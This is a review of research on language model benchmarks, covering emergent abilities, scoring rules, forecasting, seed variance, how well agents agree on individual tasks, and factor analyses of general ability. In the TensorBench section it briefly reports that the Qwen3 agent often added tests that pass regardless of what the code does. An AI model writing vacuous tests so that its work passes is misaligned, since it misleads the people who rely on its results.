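| Average number of errors in 20 steps | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| One-step question | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Only the third model appears able to do the 20-step task, though the first already gets 80% of the steps right. The scoring rule also changes the difficulty ranking. With all-or-nothing scoring, the 20-step task is harder than the one-step question for the first two models and easier for the third. If each correct step earned credit, the 20-step task would be easier for all three. But the 5-step task stays easier than the 20-step task under all-or-nothing scoring, so this rule doesn't necessarily change the ranking of tasks made of the same kind of step.

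Part of the jump in this example comes from the choice of models. The second model makes half as many errors per step as the first, but the third makes only a tenth as many as the second. If each model in a series halved the error rate of the one before, starting from a per-step accuracy of 0.8, success on 20 steps would rise from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. That rise is still steep, but hardly sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues also list two causes of apparent emergence that involve sampling: too few large models, and too few test questions to detect small models' rare successes.

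They tested their argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models' accuracy was above chance.

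The same paper reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. BIG-bench rarely uses other rules, which weakens this as evidence that the scoring rules cause the jumps. When Ye and colleagues kept only results scored by these two rules and one measure of overlapping text, they retained 93% of the records. A better test is to rescore the same answers with a different rule. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to do this for tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under multiple-choice scoring, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score penalises a model by the squared difference between its probabilities and the correct answer.

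### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already checked part of this explanation. On six emergent tasks, loss improved among small models while accuracy stayed near chance, which supports the idea that the usual scores miss early progress. But on three tasks that required written answers, performance still jumped under every available measure, including ones that gave partial credit.

Berti and colleagues also question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. The answer 2724 is only one edit away from that, but it is off by 7,000. They also object to the cutoff in the BIG-bench analysis, which counted a curve as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. Even a curve with the scores of 5, 6, 7 and 90 from the earlier table would not count as emergent under that rule.

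Stronger evidence comes from plotting models by loss instead of size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (which covers 57 subjects) and C-Eval, performance stayed near chance until the loss on training text fell below a threshold, and then rose. This happened whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so the threshold depended on how much a model had learned and not directly on its size.

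*Training Trajectories* found a similar pattern across BIG-bench tasks.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots performance against perplexity, a measure of loss in which lower is better. Twelve tasks with high linearity improved gradually as perplexity fell, while six with high breakthroughness improved steeply once it dropped below 8. Perplexity works here like a single scale of ability. Some tasks have steeper curves on it than others, so their difficulty ranking can change. But the researchers picked the six tasks for their breakthroughs, so the contrast doesn't show how common such tasks are.

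Loss does not fully measure ability. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found that two models with the same perplexity differed greatly in what they could do. Berti and colleagues also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds were visible in the loss itself.

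The scoring argument therefore explains jumps on long, exact answers well, but not all jumps. Even the jumps it explains can matter in practice. Someone who needs all 20 steps done correctly benefits greatly when the success rate rises from 12% to 82%, even if the accuracy of each step improved smoothly.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted its average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from training runs that used up to 1,000 times less compute. But as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes, OpenAI also found that performance on individual problems could fall as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly. Average performance can therefore be forecast accurately even if the difficulty ranking of the problems changes as models grow.

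Ye and colleagues tried to predict individual BIG-bench results from 56,143 records covering 51 models in six families. Their best method used the model's family and size, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt, and it explained more than 95% of the variance in results left out of its training data. It did almost as well on emergent tasks (94%) as on others (95%). However, the training records often included the same task with a related model or a different number of examples, so the method could predict a breakthrough from a similar record that already showed it.

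When they withheld whole model families and whole tasks together, the share of variance explained fell to 86%. The method often overestimated performance and sometimes predicted breakthroughs that did not happen. Predicting the performance of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models from the remaining records was still difficult, and this forecast matters most for new abilities.

One of the simpler methods tested assumes a shared difficulty ranking. It predicts a score by adding a model's overall strength and a task's overall easiness to the average score. The best methods were much more accurate. This is only weak evidence against a shared ranking, because the simple method also ignores the models' sizes and cannot represent scores that flatten out near 0% or 100%.

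#### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 will choose it if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but not if one wrong option gets 0.6. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024).

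For each question, they correlated the scores of the models in a family with their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%, and it fell further when they scored answers only as right or wrong. Using the Brier score did little to restore the correlation. This qualifies the advice in the 2023 paper, which had the same first author, because a smooth score can remove an apparent jump without making the result predictable.

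The effect can also change difficulty rankings. If larger models give more probability to a wrong option, a question can be harder for them than for smaller models, even though they also give the correct answer more probability.

#### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to rise again, and the average then improved sharply.

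Wu and Lo attribute the early decline on hard questions to an easier task that distracts the model, the same explanation researchers have offered for inverse scaling. One hard question asks in which direction heat "doesn't" flow. Small models assigned a probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the negation.

The grouping probably produces part of this pattern. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the jump, then plotted the same models' results. The smallest models are close to chance on every question, so a group selected for low scores must drop below chance somewhere. Wu and Lo's example from the easiest group is a question about what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models seem unlikely to have learned the answer, 90%. They may have tended to pick the first option or the largest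 number. If larger models lose such a tendency, they will do worse on questions where it happened to give the right answer, and the ranking will change even though the questions are just as hard to answer from knowledge.

To forecast the jump, Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to performance on easy and hard questions, using only the models below the threshold. They then extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On three datasets, this predicted the rise better than fitting one S-shaped curve to overall accuracy. But the result is more a reconstruction than a forecast, because they located the threshold by eye after seeing the jump and chose the form of the curves to suit the shapes they had observed.

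*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes another approach, in which Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task so that the jump in ability occurred at a smaller size. They then used this shift to predict the size at which the jump would occur without fine-tuning.

### Models of the same size trained from different seeds

Most scaling curves use one training run at each size, so some jumps may be due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size on addition and counting, changing only the random seed. They tested the models on problems longer than those in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could solve the longer problems and one that mostly could not. Depending on the seed, the scaling curve was nearly straight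 or had a sharp jump.

Suppose that 20% of small models and 80% of large ones learn a task, and that models score 90% if they learn it and 5% if they don't. The average score is then 22% for small models and 73% for large ones. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a jump from 5% to 90%, a 32% chance of seeing no change and a 4% chance of seeing the reverse. A jump would be a real difference between those two models, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

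Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, even where the most common score jumped. Successful and failed runs still formed two distinct groups under a continuous measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created the split. No model below a certain size learned the addition task, and models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded. A single failed run therefore cannot show that a model is too small to learn the task.

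Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with two small Qwen2.5 models. They replaced each model's final layers with random values and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. The experiment is only a substitute for full training, and the split mostly reflected answer format rather than knowledge. Still, it shows that some copies of a model can appear unable to do a benchmark at all while other copies do not.

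Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, analyzed two sets of public results, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The curves were continuous, though some rose and fell. Pooling so many models would hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different families, so this result does not rule out sudden gains within a family.

Differences between random seeds can also make performance decline as models get larger. On the counting task of Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though accuracy among the successful runs kept rising with size. Researchers need several training runs at each size, as in the BERT experiment, to distinguish this kind of decline from one in which every larger model does worse.

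## Task-by-task correlations among deployed agents

The scaling studies mostly compared models that one developer trained in similar ways, but users usually choose between finished agents from rival companies. Several groups have run such agents on the same tasks and measured how strongly their successes correlate. The correlations range from above 0.7 to about zero, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and scoring.

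### METR's two correlation matrices

The earliest of these figures comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. The average correlation between models is given as 0.73 in the main text and 0.71 in the appendix, which contains the full matrix.

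Long tasks are harder for nearly every model, so some of this agreement only reflects task length. To remove that part, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model that predicts its success rate from the time a task takes a person. They then calculated

excess success rate = (observed success rate − predicted success rate) / predicted success rate

If the curve predicts 50% on a one-hour task and the model succeeds in 75% of its runs, its excess success rate is 0.5, which is the 25-point difference divided by the predicted 50%. The average correlation between models' excess success rates is 0.38, so a task that is unusually hard for its length for one model tends to be unusually hard for others too. Kwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share sources of difficulty other than length. One candidate is "messiness", their term for features such as a changing environment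 or a limited resource. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones.

Some of the 0.38 correlation may come from errors in the predictions. If the people who timed a task were unusually slow, the curves predict too little success for every model, so all the models do better than predicted. The curves also miss a jump in success rates between tasks that take under a minute and longer ones. These shared errors make the differences between actual and predicted success correlate across models, even if the models have nothing else in common.

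Dividing by the prediction also gives long tasks a lot of weight. Where the curve predicts 95%, the excess cannot exceed about 0.05, but where it predicts 1%, a single success in eight runs gives an excess of 11.5. If the coefficient is Pearson's, a few lucky runs could therefore shift it considerably. The paper does not name the coefficient or call either figure a rank correlation, so 0.71 and 0.38 do not directly measure agreement between the models' difficulty rankings. It also gives no same-model baseline, so 0.38 may be closer than it looks to the highest correlation that noise allows.

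A later attempt to identify the shared sources of difficulty mostly failed. A researcher had GPT-5.4 explore METR's longer tasks and grade each on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether an agent can check its own score with little effort or needs a new idea. The researcher then compared the grades with how far four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on average, departed from their predicted success rates. The three properties the researcher had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one in the unexpected direction. In a wider set, only whether known approaches are enough to solve the task was significant, and only barely, on one of three measures.

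This null result is only weak evidence that the properties don't matter, because the confidence intervals were wide and the tasks were all automatically gradable. The analysis also averaged over four models, so it could detect difficulty they share but not specialisation among them.

### Rival agents near the frontier

Agreement is often lower on tests that challenge the newest agents. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 programming tasks that engineers had written for large, real code projects. Each model attempted each task five times and could earn partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the Pearson correlation between their task scores was only 0.42. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

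Having only five runs per task explains little of why Opus's and Astra's scores correlate at only 0.42. The published intervals imply that Opus's scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points across tasks, and Astra's about 28. Runs on the same task vary much less, by 13.6 and 7.3 points on average. By the reliability formula, two agents with identical true scores and this much noise would correlate at about 0.95, so correcting for noise raises the correlation only to about 0.44. Sampling error from using 100 tasks is larger, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.57, but even the upper end is far below 0.95.

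The choice of tasks matters more. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks because they were hard for current frontier models, and both leaders get full marks on only four. Adding 100 tasks that both always solve would raise their correlation from 0.42 to about 0.69, close to METR's average, even though they would disagree just as much on the original tasks.

Strict grading rules can also produce large reversals. On one task about cancelling queued jobs, Opus scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose overall score is less than half of Opus's, averaged 75.6%. The benchmark gives no credit to a change that breaks certain conditions, however good the rest of it is, so Opus may have done most of this task well.

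Yan and Kjolstad (2026), in *TensorBench*, found even less agreement. They ran seven agents once each on 199 proposed changes to a framework for numerical computing. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two agents get the same result with how often they would if their results were unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

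Claude Opus 4.7 passed 129 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 117. Both passed 78 and both failed 31, so they had the same result on 54.8% of tasks. If their results were independent, agents with these totals would agree on 52.6% of tasks, so kappa is only 0.05. Noise in single runs lowers kappa, but two identical agents should still reach about 0.33 to 0.50 under the two distributions of success rates considered earlier.

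The grading probably lowers agreement further. To pass, a change has to satisfy the project's existing tests and any tests the agent adds. An agent that writes demanding tests can therefore fail a task that a less careful agent passes. Two language models audited the runs and found that in about a quarter of its runs, Qwen3, the weakest agent, added tests that would pass whatever the code did.

In the same data, Claude and GPT each gained 20 to 22 points from one generation to the next, but on different kinds of task.

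| Kind of task (number of tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds (199) | 42.7% | 64.8% | 38.7% | 58.8% |
| User-facing functions (99) | 49.5% | 61.6% | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| Scheduling (37) | 24.3% | 73.0% | 27.0% | 51.4% |
| Runtime (28) | 39.3% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Data formats (20) | 40.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |

On the 20 data-format tasks, Claude went from 8 successes to 19 and GPT from 10 to 11. On runtime tasks, Claude gained one success and GPT gained seven. Each agent had only one run per task, but luck is unlikely to explain Claude's 11 extra successes on data formats.

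Agents also differ in how well they handle tasks with long descriptions. When tasks are grouped into quarters by description length, GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 66% in the third quarter to 38% in the longest, and three other agents' rates fell just as steeply. Opus 4.7, the strongest agent, rose from 58% to 74%, its best result in any quarter. Specialisation is a more likely explanation than difficulty rankings changing with strength, because GPT-5.5 is nearly as strong as Opus 4.7 and its pass rate still fell.

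*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because four of its models tied. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two versions of DeepSeek Flash each completed 43 of 61 tasks. Pairs of these models had different results on 6 to 14 tasks, which corresponds to correlations from 0.76 down to 0.45. But there were nine tasks that none of the 12 models in the study completed. Without those nine, the correlations range from 0.60 down to 0.06.

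### Answer keys and apparent specialisation

Two models that are equally good at a task can also differ on many questions because of how they answer. Luo and colleagues examined this with their 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Many pairs of models have almost the same total score but succeed on different questions. For example, OpenBuddy and Smaug, each with 70 billion parameters, differ by seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy is better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug is better at logical deduction about three objects.

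The total scores of a variant of Microsoft's Phi-3 and a DeepSeek model differ by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions one model is right and the other is wrong. The correlation between their question-by-question results is about 0.24.

Much of this pattern depends on which answer is correct. On a logic task called Web of Lies, BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. Their difficulty rankings are opposites, presumably because BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No". Lettered options can have a similar effect. On a task about humorous misspellings, one variant of Mistral 7B did about 30 points better than another when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C.

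Luo and colleagues tested how common this is by checking whether questions with the same correct answer sit close together on their fitted map of models and questions. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for complete grouping, the score was 0.96 for "Yes" or "No" questions but only 0.37 for questions with lettered options, which make up about 70% of the benchmark. The answer key therefore accounts for much of the apparent specialisation on some tasks, but probably a smaller part overall.

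The scoring method also contributes. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice answer by the probability the model gives to the option's letter or to its full text. In an experiment with 18 models and identical prompts, scoring by letter rather than full text increased the grouping by 0.09, or by 0.06 with the weakest model left out.

Some differences remain after accounting for the answer key. When Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do well on questions with a given answer, the grouping of "Yes" and "No" questions fell to 0.37. In a sample of 100 models, positions on the map still improved predictions of held-out results after similar terms had accounted for the task and the correct answer. The Phi model scored 92% on ordering adjectives but only 22% on recognising geometric shapes, while the DeepSeek model scored 56% on both.

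Removing the estimated answer tendencies from the scores moves the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. But the adjusted ranking is not necessarily fairer. After a similar adjustment in the experiment with 18 models, the ranking's correlation with the one obtained by scoring the full text of the options fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* seems to suggest the opposite, that strong models agree more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers.

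But this measure tracks which wrong option a model picks, while a difficulty ranking depends on which questions it fails. Two strong models could fail mostly different questions and still choose the same tempting option on the few they both miss. Errors in the answer key would also increase this agreement, because strong models would both choose the correct option and be marked wrong.

### The gain from an ideal choice of model

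If agents specialise, sending each task to the agent best suited to it should beat using any single agent. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the possible gain for 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten runs per question. An ideal choice of model for each question would cut the best single model's errors by 54% on average. With ten attempts from every model and a perfect judge to pick out the correct answers, the reduction would be 82%. All the authors list an affiliation with Martian, which sells model routing, the service whose potential they measured.

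The 54% is an average of 16 percentages, so benchmarks with few remaining errors influence it heavily. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, accuracy rises from 94% to 99%, which removes 83% of the errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a computer's command line, accuracy rises from 40.8% to 49.0%, which removes only 14% of the errors. Average accuracy across all the benchmarks rises from 82.4% to 88.8%, which removes just over a third of the errors. When the best model fails one of the hardest agent tasks, the other models usually fail it too.

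Luck inflates estimates of this kind. Suppose 21 identical agents each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten runs each, the best of them will appear to succeed about 79% of the time, although choosing between them would not improve accuracy. Fowler and colleagues correct for this by estimating the result with unlimited runs, which lowers the average accuracy of the ideal choice from 89.4% to 88.8%. The correction is uncertain because they had only ten runs per question and found that the simplest form of their method needs about 50, so they fitted a more flexible curve instead.

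The larger figure of 82% is even weaker evidence of specialisation, because a perfect judge also helps a single model that makes several attempts, by picking a successful attempt whenever there is one.

Other estimates of what several models could achieve together also show moderate gains. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that the best of three models scores 88.4% on a benchmark of business questions, while taking the highest of the three scores on each question gives 92.8%. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) compares ten models on 157 planning tasks in simulated environments. GPT-6 Astra completed 126 tasks, and the ten models together completed 142. Astra therefore completed 89% of the tasks that at least one model completed, which is close to what a single difficulty ranking would predict. Each model had only one run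 per task, so luck may explain some of the 16 tasks that other models completed and Astra did not.

### Why agreement looks lower near the frontier

METR found that models of very different strength largely agree on which tasks are hard, while leading rival models in the newer studies often agree much less. This could mean that agents share a broad order of difficulty but differ on the tasks at the edge of what they can do. But the studies used different tasks, and METR's cover a much wider range of difficulty, which raises correlations.

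Results from wide collections of agents support a broadly shared order of task difficulty. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model, which gives each task a single difficulty, to public results from four benchmarks for coding agents. They split each agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold. On two of the benchmarks, they used the fitted model to predict the results of new combinations of familiar language models and scaffolds, and its predictions were significantly better than those based on each task's average success rate. Such a model can predict well across a wide range of agents even if the hardest tasks rank differently for the best few, so these results do not settle whether the shared order holds near the frontier.

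Averaging over groups of questions also produces high agreement between models. In *RealFin* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, ten models' rankings of the question classes have an average Spearman correlation of 0.91, but this doesn't show how closely the models agree on individual questions. By contrast, the six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of visual perception, succeed on largely different questions. However, the best model solves only 9 of 85, so most of the questions cannot be ranked.

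Yan and Kjolstad's results cover pairs of agents with small and large gaps in strength on the same tasks. Kappa is 0.05 between the two strongest agents and −0.07 between Opus 4.7 and the much weaker GPT-5.3-Codex, so agreement is no higher across the wide gap. The highest value, 0.43, is between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, which share a developer and a scaffold. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 are also fairly close in strength but come from rival developers, and their kappa is 0.26. Shared training and software may therefore matter more than similar strength, though all these values are uncertain because they come from single runs.

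Leading models disagree more than noise and a narrow range of tasks can explain. On the Roblox benchmark, where every model had 16 attempts per task, Turkel and colleagues tested for a difference between two models on each of the 84 tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash are 0.1 points apart overall but differ significantly on 17 tasks, with one model ahead on nine and the other on eight. Luck alone would produce about four such differences at most. A narrow range of tasks can lower a correlation, but it cannot make two models' success rates differ on the same task.

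## Correlations between benchmarks: one general ability or several

Leading agents can succeed on different tasks, yet a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even in unrelated subjects. This may be because models differ mainly in one general ability, in which case we would expect jumps to be uniform across categories. Or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once, in which case a jump could occur in any category they chose to work on.

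### Epoch AI's correlation matrix

The median correlation of 0.73 mentioned earlier comes from a matrix with one Spearman correlation for each pair of benchmarks. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The page's overview gives a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Its analysis section reverses these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks instead of 17. The overview's medians are more plausible, because two mathematics tests should rank models more similarly than a mathematics test and a coding test. The gap is small in either version, so a benchmark's subject has little effect on how it ranks models.

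Individual correlations in the matrix are unreliable because some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The median of more than 100 pairs is more reliable.

Release dates are a bigger problem. Epoch AI points out that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and that models so far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

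An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose developers improve programming and mathematics through separate work, and average scores in both rise by 10 points a year. Among models released in the same year, the two scores are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Over five yearly generations, differences in release year add 200 to the variance of each score, and other differences add 25. The correlation across all the models is therefore 200/225, or 0.89, even though it is zero within each year.

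### Components and factors

Principal component analysis condenses a table of benchmark scores into a few numbers per model. Analysts usually rescale the benchmarks to have equal variance, then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, which is called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the first component accounts for most of the variance, one number per model can reproduce most of the table.

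When all pairs of K benchmarks have the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With ten benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance is 10% if r is zero, 55% if r is 0.5 and 76% if r is 0.73. A share of about 75% is therefore much the same finding as an average correlation of 0.73, not separate evidence of a general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found the same share for the first component of eight tests in Danish.

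Factor analysis starts from an explicit model of the scores. With one factor, the rescaled score of model m on benchmark b is

score = λ_b × f_m + e_mb

where f_m is the model's level on the factor, λ_b is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it reflects the factor), and e_mb is specific to that model and benchmark. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, the product of the two. If some benchmarks correlate much more strongly than their loadings predict, the analyst adds another factor for what they have in common. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the aim is to separate the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each.

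Analysts also need a rule for how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with more variance than a single benchmark. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it has more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both rules to 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model with one reasoning setting. The largest factor had as much variance as 9.53 benchmarks, above the cut-off of 1.79 from random data. The second had 0.91, below both Kaiser's cut-off of 1 and the random-data cut-off of 1.57, so both rules kept only the first.

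A factor describes a pattern in the scores and need not correspond to anything inside a model. Krakauer (discussed below) cites an old argument by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson that a general factor can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of small, unrelated skills. Suppose there are 100 such skills, and each benchmark depends equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks share 25 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though no general ability exists.

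### General capability and "Claudiness"

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its main weights were positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond's science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

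The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work. Its largest negative weights were on vision tests and FrontierMath's hardest tier. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

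A high score on the second component means that a model was worse at mathematics and vision, and better at agentic tasks, than its overall strength would suggest. It does not mean that Claude models were bad at mathematics in absolute terms. The second component must have both positive and negative weights because it has to be unrelated to the first, whose weights are all positive. The five lowest-scoring models included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component seems to reflect the developer more than the model's strength.

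Missing scores make the result less certain. The analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may have made related models look more alike than they are.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a similar pattern in a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest. Predictions based on two components had the lowest error. The first component again had weights of the same sign on every benchmark and ranked models much as their average scores did.

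Four of the five models at one end of the second component were Claude models. GPT-5.4 was at the other end with four small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, so this component does not rank models by strength either. It contrasts benchmarks for coding and long documents with those for competition mathematics and web-search agents, so it only partly matches Epoch AI's component. The two analyses are also not fully independent, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos took some scores from Epoch AI.

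Both results suggest that models rank in mostly the same order across benchmarks, with some differences due to what their developers emphasise. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but not in software engineering, which fits this pattern.

Two components can predict scores well without showing which of two leading models is better at a given task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method had a median error of 4.6 points, which is small enough to place a model roughly but often larger than the difference between leading models.

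### Why studies find different numbers of abilities

Several research groups have used factor analysis to count the abilities behind benchmark scores, and their answers range from one to eight. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text).

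This result is probably due in part to the sample, which mixed plain pretrained models with instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. The factors may therefore partly reflect training methods, and a sample of only tuned models might not have shown the same split. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with so few AI models in the sample.

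*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample of 591 models and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance. A statistical model with only one factor did not fit well, although later papers often cite the study as a one-factor result. The final statistical model added a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed for extra correlation between certain pairs of tests.

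The average correlation in their data was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical human samples. Part of the difference comes from test length, since scores on longer tests contain less noise. Among the six tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of subjects. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, which is a standard part of broad human intelligence tests.

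*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, with a range of 0.11 to 0.93. These figures describe the structure of a single benchmark. The lowest correlation was between Sports Understanding and Web of Lies, the logic task on which some models in Luo and colleagues' data always gave the same answer, so low correlations with that task may partly reflect answering habits.

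Parallel analysis kept five factors, but one of them accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. That factor was closely related to model size, and the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for size.

The dominant factor also depended on the scale of the scores. When Kearns converted accuracies to a form of log-odds, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Adding model size as a control barely changed these shares, so the conversion, rather than the control for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

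*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing each benchmark's upward trend over time reduced this to 77%. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment reduced the largest factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval for the drop included zero. Release dates probably explain part of the general factor, but these results suggest they do not explain all of it. Models released at the same time still differ in size and training compute, which could affect many scores at once.

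| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 varied tasks | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, mostly from MMLU | A general factor and a weaker one |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 benchmarks | Eight factors |
| Kearns | A large leaderboard sample | 19 parts of one benchmark | Five factors, one dominant |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | One component |
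| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 benchmarks | Two components |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | One factor |

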